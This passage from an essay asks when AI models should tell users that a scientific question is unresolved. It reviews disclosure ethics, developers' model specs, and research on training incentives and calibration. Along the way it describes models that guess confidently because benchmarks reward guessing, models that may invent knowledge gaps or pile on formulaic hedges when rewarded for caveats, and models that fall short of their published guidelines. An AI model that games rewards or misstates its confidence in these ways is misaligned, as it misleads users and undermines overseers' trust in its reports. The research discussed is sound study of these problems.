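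Such campaigns can mislead people with true statements. Biologists in the 1960s didn't know in detail how smoke turns a healthy cell into a cancerous one. The campaigns used that gap to cast doubt on whether smoking causes cancer, which the evidence had already settled. Someone could misuse the gap in the science of anaesthesia in the same way, by arguing that doctors can't know the drugs work if they can't explain how.

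An assistant that looked for a dispute to report on every subject could do this by accident. Its users might then react like people in experiments that Gustafson and Rice review, who had more doubts about vaccines and thought scientists were more divided after reading that vaccine safety was in dispute. But in one experiment, the same account of a dispute made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents less supportive.

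Context can prevent some of this damage. When people read a caveat about vaccines and autism together with an account of where the weight of evidence lay, they saw scientists as *more* certain. In two experiments on climate change, an account of a scientific dispute made scientists seem less certain, but Gustafson and Rice report that warning people about the tactic beforehand could eliminate the effect.

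## When should an assistant say that a question is open?

Tobacco companies misled people by dwelling on real gaps in knowledge, so an assistant that reported every gap could mislead people too. An assistant that never mentions gaps also misleads people, though in a different way. Experiments on trust help predict how readers will react to learning that a question is open, but they can't show whether an assistant should tell them, because that depends on what it owes its users.

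### What a complete-looking answer implies

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people communicate more than their words literally mean. He assumed that speakers cooperate by trying to be truthful and relevant, and to give as much information as the conversation needs but no more. Listeners rely on this to work out what a speaker means but hasn't said, which Grice called an *implicature*. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a philosophy job and mentions only that the candidate's English is excellent and that he attended tutorials regularly. Because the teacher must know more than that, and knows that the reader wants more, the reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy.

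Someone who asks how anaesthesia works and reads the seamless answer can reason in the same way. If nobody knew how the drugs make patients unconscious, that would be one of the most relevant things to tell her. Every sentence in the answer is true, but none of them mentions this, so she wrongly concludes that somebody knows.

The argument from honesty has four premises. The first three are that readers draw this inference, that developers can foresee this, and that one more sentence would prevent it. The fourth is that it is a failure of honesty to let someone form a false belief one could easily have prevented, even if everything one says is true.

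Critics can object that readers don't draw the inference, because they know that a four-sentence answer leaves things out. But readers expect a short answer to leave out details, not the fact that nobody can answer the main part of their question. Still, the experiments on chatbots haven't tested whether readers draw the inference.

Critics can also object that failing to inform someone isn't the same as deceiving them. Most people think deceiving is worse, and an assistant may have no intentions. But the reader ends up with the same false belief whatever the assistant intended, and the company that trained it can help prevent that.

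Grice's theory also counts against telling people too much. If speakers say only what the conversation needs, then mentioning a gap in knowledge implies that the gap matters. Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol she can take, and the assistant adds that scientists don't fully understand how the drug relieves pain. The statement is true, but she may wrongly conclude that the safe dose is in doubt.

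### Where people can judge for themselves

People take most of what they believe about medicine and physics on trust, which usually serves them well on settled questions. But an open question has no established answer for them to defer to. Suppose trials haven't shown whether surgery or physiotherapy works better for a patient's knee. Her choice should then depend largely on how she feels about surgery, time off work and the chance of having to try again. If she thinks doctors know which treatment is better, she may leave the decision to them, even though their expertise can't settle it.

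The UK Supreme Court relied on a similar idea in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which meant a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, and the baby was badly injured. The court ruled that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if they should know that this particular patient would. The ruling concerns doctors and known risks, but the court's approach of starting from what the patient would care about, rather than what doctors usually mention, also works for an assistant facing open questions.

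When an assistant says that a question is open, it can also mention what researchers have ruled out. Otherwise people may hear "nobody knows" as "your guess is as good as anyone's". The amateur physicists who derive α from the golden ratio show where that misreading can lead. Experts can rule out many answers long before they find the right one. For example, nobody knows how anaesthetics remove consciousness, but the drugs also work on worms, so the power of suggestion can't be the explanation. When a question is open, a person can reasonably suspend judgment, or decide according to her own priorities if she has to act, but she isn't entitled to believe whatever she likes.

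### When clarity ends an inquiry

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* that people use a feeling of clarity to decide when to stop thinking. Keil made a similar point about the feeling of understanding, but Nguyen adds that other people can exploit the feeling. Someone who wants to end an inquiry can offer an account that *feels* clear, without hiding any evidence. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories, which seem to explain everything at once, and bureaucratic metrics, which turn complicated values into simple numbers.

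A clear answer could end someone's inquiry, even if the company that trained the assistant to write clearly didn't intend that. A vague answer would be no better, because people need to understand something about a subject before they can wonder about the rest. The argument supports a clear explanation that also says what is still unknown. It would be stronger if researchers had shown that people ask more about a question when they learn it is open.

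The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warn in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that scientists may favour questions that suit AI tools and mistake this narrower set for everything worth testing. They call this an illusion of *exploratory breadth*, and fear that scientists will produce more while understanding less.

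There was little sign of this by 2025, at least in how scientists write. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. They measured how diverse each field's topics were by calculating the distance between random pairs of papers from the same year, from 0 for two papers that use the same terms equally often to 1 for two with no terms in common.

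The average distance hardly changed in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the fall began long before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after about 2021. In the health and life sciences, it fell faster after 2022, but most of the decline disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 common phrases about licences, data and who did what. Biomedical papers had begun to include more of this standard text, so most of the decline was probably not what Messeri and Crockett feared.

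It's easy to see how standard text could have this effect. If two papers share nothing except boilerplate that makes up a share *q* of each, the distance between them is

√(1 − *q*)

so boilerplate that makes up 5% of each paper lowers the distance from 1 to about 0.97, even if the two papers have completely different topics.

This method could also miss the kind of narrowing that Messeri and Crockett describe. If a specialism produces 1% of a discipline's papers, both papers will come from it in only 1 in 10,000 random pairs, or about ten of the 100,000 pairs in each sample that Bekkerman and colleagues compared. Every anaesthesia researcher could start working on the same receptor without visibly changing the average for the life sciences. Two papers can also use the same terms but ask different questions. So the study is good evidence against a broad, sudden change by 2025, but not against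 narrowing within specialisms or in later years.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% smaller than research that didn't. But they included AI methods going back decades, many of which analyse large datasets, so the narrowing may have more to do with where data is plentiful than with chatbots' answers.

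Assistants could change what scientists work on even if their answers were flawless. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) models a researcher who spends time finding out whether a project is promising, then either drops it or develops it. Time she spends improving one paper can't be spent on the next, and if AI speeds up the other stages of her work, her time becomes more valuable.

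A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose each project takes a fixed *T* months of exploring and writing up, and *b* months of further development capture a share *b*/(1 + *b*) of its possible value. The value per month is then

*b* / [(1 + *b*)(*T* + *b*)]

which is highest when *b* = √*T*. If *T* is 4 months, the researcher should spend 2 more on development, which captures 67% of the project's value. If AI cuts *T* to 1 month, she should spend only 1 more and settle for 50%. She produces more than twice as much value per month, but leaves more of each project unfinished. The exception is AI that speeds up the development stage itself, which makes projects more thorough in Duede and colleagues' model.

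The model is theoretical, but it suggests that researchers leave some questions unresolved because their time is valuable. Telling them about open questions wouldn't change that. It could also narrow research if thousands of scientists asked the same assistant what was open in their field and got the same list. The argument from inquiry is therefore a reason for an assistant to mention gaps to curious readers, but a weaker reason to expect science as a whole to benefit.

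### The case for leaving gaps out

Most people who ask an assistant a question want to do something with the answer. A parent with a feverish child needs to know what dose of medicine to give, and a cook whose sauce has split needs to know what to add. Neither would want a survey of unsolved problems in pharmacology or food chemistry.

In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", partly in response to user feedback, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This is fair evidence that both caveats and overconfident wording annoyed people, but not that they would mind a specific sentence about an open question. User feedback also underreports missing caveats, because people can't complain about a gap they never noticed. An assistant can be both useful and honest by giving the practical answer, such as a dose, before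 saying what is unknown.

A fifteen-word caveat takes about four seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If it helps 1 reader in 100, readers spend a total of about six minutes for each person helped. Losing readers' attention is a bigger problem. Someone who sees nineteen irrelevant caveats is likely to skip the twentieth, which might be the one about her liver. This is a good reason to mention few gaps, be specific about them, and drop the stock warnings that now wear out readers' patience.

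Critics also have reason to worry that disclosure could misrepresent settled science. Suppose that 5% of the questions people ask are open, and that a model recognises 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the settled ones as open. Out of 1,000 questions, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95, so about two-thirds of its flags would be false. Cutting the error rate on settled questions to 1% would make about 83% of the flags correct. An assistant therefore needs strong grounds for calling a question open, such as a recent review that describes it as open. If it merely can't find an answer, it should say that instead. With that safeguard, it can mention real gaps without casting doubt on everything else, especially if it also states what is settled.

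Finally, readers who want to know what is still unsolved can always ask "What don't we know about this?" and get an answer as long as they like. This works well for people who already have the habit, and they could even make it a standing instruction. But it doesn't help the people the disclosure is for, who don't know there is anything to ask about. Someone who thinks doctors know how anaesthetics remove consciousness, for example, has no reason to check.

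### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and priorities the company wants the model to have. Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and to share relevant information by default unless other considerations outweigh this. It also asks Claude not to create false impressions deliberately through technically true statements or selective framing. On contested questions, it wants balanced information but warns against false balance where the evidence is clear. Anthropic has no separate rule about questions that nobody can answer, so any duty to point them out unprompted has to come from the default of sharing relevant information.

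OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls a public description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, has five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises two that bear on open questions. Honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model itself is uncertain about. Human agency, which is closer to the argument from autonomy, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

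An earlier version, from October 2025, gave more detailed instructions. OpenAI (2025) told models to express uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and to be more explicit when a wrong answer could do more harm. It counted deliberately withholding information as lying by omission if the information "would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". When views differed, models were to give each one attention in proportion to how widely it was accepted and how well the evidence supported it. If there was no valid opposing view, they were to answer plainly, without "excessive qualifications".

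OpenAI also listed five sources of uncertainty: the model's limited knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear requests, limits in the nature of the world (such as private information and historical counterfactuals), and predictions about the future. An unsolved scientific problem such as the origin of α doesn't fit any of these well, because no one knows the answer yet but a physicist may find it next year.

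The omission matters because the 2025 version ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. "Nobody has explained this yet" should count as a confident right answer. But if a model treated it as no answer, the ranking would favor offering a hedged guess instead if the guess seemed likely to be right.

If a user pressed one of OpenAI's models on whether it was conscious, OpenAI wanted it to acknowledge that people debate whether AI can have subjective experience, but explicitly told it not to bring the subject up unprompted. That is a sensible default for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. It also shows that OpenAI didn't think a model should mention a question just because it was unresolved.

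So neither Anthropic's constitution nor the 2025 Model Spec included a general instruction to say unprompted that a question is open, although both had broader rules that would sometimes require it. OpenAI has since revised its text, and in August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the October version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The general approach is therefore probably the same, even if some of the wording has changed.

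Models don't always follow such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) used 2,360 prompts to test 16 models from six developers against the guidelines that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish for their own models, and found that the models consistently fell short. In the main analysis, a model from each of those three companies graded how well that company's models followed its own guidelines, so harsh grading by a competitor's model can't explain the gaps.

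### A test, and five cases

OpenAI's 2025 rule is a good starting point, but it covers only what people do. The arguments from honesty and inquiry also concern what people believe and what they ask next. Under a broader test, an assistant would say that a question is open when knowing this could change the user's decision, belief or next question.

The word "could" needs a limit, because almost any fact could change somebody's mind about something. The Supreme Court's reasonable person helps set one. A gap should count only if a reasonable person in the user's position who understood the evidence would change her belief about what she asked. Otherwise, an assistant would have to mention any gap that might frighten or confuse someone.

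Suppose an adult with a headache asks how much paracetamol she can take. The usual limit for a healthy adult is 4 grams in 24 hours. Scientists still debate how the drug relieves pain, but the assistant should leave that out because it doesn't affect how much she can take. If she adds that she weighs 42 kilograms, the assistant should tell her that doctors have less evidence about the right limit for very light adults and that their guidelines differ, because this could change her decision. It should also suggest that she ask a pharmacist. If she asked how paracetamol works, the assistant should include the debate about pain relief.

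Suppose a twelve-year-old wants help with an essay on why the dinosaurs died out. The assistant should explain that a huge asteroid hit what is now Mexico about 66 million years ago, and that most scientists consider the impact the main cause. Researchers still argue about how much volcanic eruptions in India contributed. A sentence on that debate would make the essay more accurate and might give the child something to look up, but it would be out of place in a list of five facts about *Tyrannosaurus*.

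In a similar example in the 2025 Model Spec, a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age. OpenAI approved of "100-150 species" and rejected an exact figure of 127. The range shows that the number is imprecise. The answer can leave out the long-running dispute over whether people or the climate killed the animals, because the user asked only how many species died out. A child who asked why the animals died out would need to hear about the dispute.

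Someone asks whether a low-carbohydrate or a low-fat diet is better for losing weight. In *Effect of Low-Fat vs Low-Carbohydrate Diet on 12-Month Weight Loss in Overweight Adults*, Christopher Gardner and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 609 overweight adults to one or the other for a year. Average weight loss was about 6.0 kilograms on the low-carbohydrate diet and 5.3 on the low-fat diet, a difference that could be due to chance. Individual results varied widely in both groups, and neither the genes nor the insulin measure the researchers tested predicted who would do better on which diet.

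This is the clearest case for disclosure. Nobody can reliably tell this person in advance which diet will suit her, so she can reasonably pick the one she finds easier to stick to. An assistant that simply recommended one would make a choice for her that the evidence doesn't settle. It also shouldn't just say "experts disagree about diet", because the diets' similar average results are useful to know.

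**Vaccine safety.** A parent asks whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. It doesn't. Anders Hviid and colleagues, for example, followed 657,461 Danish children and reported in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2019) that vaccinated children were no more likely to develop autism. Scientists don't fully understand what causes autism. If the assistant volunteered this, the parent might wonder whether the vaccine was one of the unknown causes, and might refuse it. Mentioning the gap could change the parent's decision, but only if the parent misunderstood the evidence, so the test doesn't call for mentioning it.

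If the parent asks what causes autism, the assistant should explain what is known and unknown, and make clear that researchers have ruled out the vaccine. It should also acknowledge real gaps in what is known about vaccines. For example, someone deciding when to have a booster needs to know if researchers are unsure how long protection lasts.

Suppose a neuroscientist asks what the literature shows about how anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. The open questions are much of what she wants, so a single sentence about them wouldn't be enough. She needs to know which explanations compete, what evidence distinguishes them, and when and where the assistant searched. She could lose months if the assistant leaves out an unresolved dispute, or if it says a question is open when another laboratory has already answered it.

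### Where people would still disagree

The test is less decisive when a curious reader asks how anaesthesia works but has nothing to decide. Learning that nobody can explain the loss of consciousness would change what she believes about her question, so the test favours telling her. Someone who thinks an assistant is mainly for getting things done might still leave it out, which would save her four seconds. The disagreement is about how much an accurate picture of human knowledge is worth to someone who won't act on it, and no experiment on readers can settle that.

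People who accept the test could also disagree about what counts as a contested question. If 3% of specialists reject a theory, some readers would want to know about the minority, while others would think that mentioning it makes it look bigger than it is. Giving the proportion helps, but often nobody has measured it.

A harder case is a patient who asks, the night before her operation, how anaesthesia works. Telling her that nobody knows how the drugs make her unconscious may frighten her, though it gives her no reason to cancel. One doctor might wait for her to ask more, while another might tell her now and add that anaesthetists have been putting people to sleep and waking them up again since 1846, and that they will monitor her throughout. I expect many patients would prefer the second doctor, but not all, and an assistant usually can't tell which kind of patient it is talking to.

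## How can models be trained to bring up open questions?

Developers shape a model's behaviour largely by rewarding some answers over others. The usual rewards favour answers that look complete, which can discourage a model from mentioning open questions.

### Why guessing pays

Language models learn in two main stages. During *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. During *post-training*, it answers questions, and developers adjust it towards answers that score well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to both stages.

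Pretraining leaves gaps in a model's knowledge because some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from regularities in the text, but no rule predicts a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a newly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They expect this even if the text contains no errors and includes many examples of people saying "I don't know", so adding more such examples wouldn't solve the problem. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

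Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance instead, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a chance *p* of being right scores *p* on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the average score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a passable answer with invented details.

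Developers pay attention to these scores when they choose data and training methods. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

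The repair is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose a developer wants a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold *t*. The model gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Its average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

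If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, giving it would lose 0.6 points on average, so "I don't know" is the better response. At 90%, answering would gain 0.6 points on average, and at 75% the two responses score the same on average. Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state the penalty in the question, because a model can't take an unstated penalty into account.

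The 2026 paper tested this on four leading models from late 2025, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table shows each model's accuracy under ordinary marking, and its average score under a rule, stated in the question, that a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns.

| Model | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, with the check | Score with penalty, one answer | Score with penalty, with the check |
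| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Developers would adopt the check for all four models if they judged by the penalised score, but for none if they judged by accuracy alone. Stating the penalty in the question also helped without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models were still badly overconfident. Without the check, all four scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, which is worse than a program that always said "I don't know" would have done.

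### A preference for plain, confident wording

Many requests have no answer key, so developers also train models on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Its scores then guide the assistant's training.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested one such reward model on short answers about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm sure it's…" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. In the human comparisons used to train the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts people rejected and 4.47% of those they preferred. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so people seem to have disliked hedging rather than liked emphasis. The gap in hedging is small, though, and hedged answers may have been worse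 in other ways.

People also take plain wording as a sign of confidence.

In a separate experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants chose whether to accept an AI's answer or look it up. They accepted nearly 90% of plainly stated answers, about the same share as for emphatic ones. An assistant that omits a doubt therefore sounds sure even if it doesn't say it is.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) later found the same bias in other reward models. It attached different confidence scores to identical answers. The reward models favoured the version with the higher score, whether people had preferred or rejected the answer.

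*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one then at the top of a leading ranking. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Hedging the right answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining. They recorded a reward model's internal activity for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, and averaged the differences to find a direction in that activity that corresponds to hedging. They removed the activity along that direction before the model scored an answer. Afterwards, the reward models tended to prefer direct wording on questions they got right and hedged wording on questions they got wrong, which is roughly what a developer would want.

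Length may matter too. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models, whose developers had tried to stop them favouring long answers, penalised correct answers for being long. But the long answers averaged 477 words and the short ones 171, so adding one sentence about a gap in knowledge would probably make much less difference.

None of these experiments tested a statement such as "nobody has explained this yet". This is a direct statement of fact rather than a hedge, so a reward model that scores down "I'm not sure" might not penalize it. Researchers could easily check this by scoring the two answers about anaesthesia, with and without the mention of the gap.

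### A reward for accurate confidence

Instead of choosing a threshold, developers can ask a model to state its confidence and reward it for being accurate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward was

*a* − (*q* − *a*)²

where *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards a right answer, and the second subtracts the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome.

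If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the model gets the highest average reward, *p*², by stating its true chance of being right. Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36 if its stated confidence is 60%, but only 0.20 if its stated confidence is 100%. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward would average 0.60 in both cases.

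The reward needs both terms because a model rewarded only for accurate confidence could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. Under the combined reward, this strategy earns 0, which is less than any honest attempt with some chance of success would earn on average.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often had too little information. The table compares results on these questions with the average on six other datasets. Lower calibration error is better.

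| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on the task the model was trained on, with little or no loss of accuracy. On other tasks, the ordinary reward made calibration worse than before training, while the calibration reward roughly halved the error, to 0.21. That is still large, and the model trained with the calibration reward sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

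The calibration reward improved the model's calibration more than asking it to reflect did. Prompting the model with ordinary training to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its calibration error on the main task only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

### The model's accuracy and the field's knowledge

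Penalizing wrong answers and rewarding accurate confidence both teach a model how often it is right, but not what a field has established. A perfectly calibrated model might still say "I don't know" both when asked for an obscure physicist's birthday and when asked why the fine-structure constant is close to 1/137, even though only the second is an open question.

The same scoring rules could work for open questions if the answer key recorded the state of knowledge. If the key for the question about α were "nobody has explained this", a model that said so would earn the full point, and its stated confidence would apply to the claim that the question is open.

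The scoring would also have to cover omissions. A grader who checked the seamless answer about anaesthesia sentence by sentence could give it full marks. Suppose instead that a model earns 1 point for correctly calling a question open and loses *L* points for calling a settled question open. If it says nothing, it loses *m* points when the question is open and none when it is settled. With a chance *p* that the question is open, calling it open pays when

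*p* > *L*/(1 + *m* + *L*)

If *L* is 9 and there is no penalty for omissions, the model should call a question open only when it is more than 90% sure that it is. If an omission loses 2 points, the threshold falls to 75%. Developers can choose how cautious the model should be, but they still need to know which questions in the training data are open.

### Where the missing information could come from

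One source of training data is statements whose certainty experts have already rated. Training on the IPCC's confidence labels helped Lacombe and colleagues' small model, though perhaps partly by teaching it the wording that goes with each label. Many medical reviews use a similar system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. These labels describe claims, so a developer would still have to work out which questions a "low" rating leaves open.

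Another approach is to train models on questions that have no answer. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) wanted models to explain why a question has no answer rather than just decline it, as their title, *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, suggests. They wrote only 20 pairs of questions by hand, five for each of four types: incomplete, ambiguous, about the future, or based on a false assumption. In one pair, the answerable question "What fruit can be found at the top of the men's Wimbledon trophy?" becomes the unanswerable "What animal can be found at the top of the men's Wimbledon trophy?"

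The model did most of the remaining work:

1. It used the pairs as a guide to turn 5,568 ordinary questions into unanswerable ones of each type.
2. The researchers told it what was wrong with each new question, showed it the original, and had it write a reply explaining the problem.
3. It scored how much each new question and reply differed from the original pair, and the researchers discarded those that were too similar.
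4. The researchers trained the model on what was left, then repeated the process with the improved model, stopping in the third round.

Deng and colleagues tested this on two small models, Vicuna 7B and LLaMA-2 7B. The trained models detected all four types of question better than the untrained ones did, and the method also beat the alternatives at classifying and replying to the questions.

This shows that a model can learn to give a reason rather than just refuse, but none of the four types covers open research questions. The method would be hard to extend to them, because changing a word can make a question flawed but can't reliably make it open. A model would need to know the mathematics to generate a pair like the two questions about irrational sums. The third step might also discard such a pair, because the two questions are almost identical.

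Systematic reviews could provide better examples. They gather the studies on a question using a stated search method, so a reader can see when and where the reviewers looked. Reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that produces them for medicine, also include a section on what research is still needed. A developer could write two answers based on a review, one that mentions the main gap it identifies and one that leaves it out, and train a model to prefer the first. Neither Damani and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues used gaps of this kind.

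Specialists would need to select the gaps, because reviewers sometimes call for more research out of habit and a lack of trials doesn't always mean a lack of knowledge. For example, no randomised trial is needed to show that general anaesthetics make patients unconscious.

Any such collection will go out of date, so a model also needs to search for recent work. Web access helped the AI agents that Yao and colleagues tested, but Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing, a model still scores best under right-or-wrong marking by making up an answer. A model may also find a paper that describes a question as unresolved and then leave the doubt out of its summary, as models often did with hedges in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests. Developers would have to reward it for keeping the doubt in.

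Graded rubrics can reward precise expressions of uncertainty as well as correct answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a paper on producing preference data efficiently, includes a five-point honesty scale. Confident answers that are entirely wrong get the lowest grade. "I don't know" falls in the middle, along with answers that contain subtle mistakes. The highest grade is for answers that are correct and confident or that express uncertainty precisely.

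On this scale, "nobody has explained how anaesthetics remove consciousness" could get the top grade as a correct, confident statement, or a middling one as a version of "I don't know". A rubric for open questions would need to distinguish explicitly between "nobody knows" and "I don't know", and the grader would need to know that the question is open. If the grader is another language model, it may have the same gaps in knowledge as the model it is grading.

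Developers could also write principles for when a model should mention an open question. In Anthropic's *constitutional AI*, introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. This would help if a model has already learned that a question is open but leaves that out of its answers. It can't supply missing knowledge, and SpecEval found that models don't reliably follow the principles their developers publish.

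A sensible first experiment would combine several of these approaches. Researchers could take recent reviews in one field, have specialists mark which questions are open and which are settled, and reward a model for getting both right. They could then test the model on another field to see whether it had learned to look for open questions or had only memorised a list.

### How the training could go wrong

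A model that is rewarded for admitting uncertainty may learn to add the same caveat to everything, and reward models don't always penalise hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analysed GPT-4V's ratings of answers to questions about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. Some of those hedges were probably justified, because it can be hard to tell what a picture shows. But the paper also found that AI judges could favour wordier, more hedged answers when the visual content was the same.

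Asking for more variety only partly solves this. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes a study in which people compared two versions of an assistant, seeing three answers from each. They had to look for natural wording and mark down formulaic or repetitive hedging. A model could meet these criteria by saying in ten different ways that more research is needed. A stricter grader would give no credit for a caveat that would fit a different question equally well. For example, it would accept "Researchers disagree about which of propofol's targets matter most" but not "scientists are still learning about anaesthesia".

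If a model is rewarded only for answers that name a gap in knowledge, it may start inventing gaps. GPT-3.5 did something similar when Steyvers and colleagues asked it to justify doubts about a correct answer. Deng and colleagues trained their models only on unanswerable questions, which could encourage the models to find fault with good questions, although the detection test did include answerable ones. Training data for open questions should therefore also include many settled questions, such as whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, and the model should lose points for suggesting doubt about them.

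Penalties for wrong answers can also teach a model not to try. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős. If a model with that success rate lost 9 points for each wrong answer, it would lose about 8.7 points per attempt on average and would score higher by skipping every problem. Under the calibration reward, an attempt with an honest confidence of 3% earns 0.0009 points on average, so the model has little incentive to try but isn't penalized for it. Developers could avoid the problem by scoring whether the model correctly says that a problem is open separately from whether its own attempt succeeds.

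Finally, a model's hedges may be a poor guide to how sure it is. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking it the same question several more times and checking how often the new answers contradicted the sentence. They then calculated its average confidence when it used each phrase, such as "I think". This method requires a model to use the phrases consistently, but not necessarily as people do.

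Within one dataset, the models were fairly consistent. The average confidence for a phrase predicted the model's confidence in new sentences containing that phrase with an error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers applied averages from one dataset to another, the error rose for every model, to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

The phrases also differed little from one another. Most models seemed to rank them in a similar order across datasets, partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When they left it out, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readers may therefore learn something from whether a model hedges at all, but much less from whether it writes "perhaps" or "probably".

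Even if a model's hedges were perfectly consistent, users couldn't tell from them whether a question is open. If a model always says that α is "likely derivable from a deeper theory", it counts as highly confident by Liu and Cohan's measure, whatever physicists think. A developer who wants users to know that nobody has explained α would do better to train the model to say so in a sentence that physicists can check.

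## How would one test whether an assistant does this well?

A developer who trains a model to say that nobody has explained α needs a way to check that the training worked. Counting abstentions isn't enough, because a vague caveat can earn full credit, as it did in Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench.

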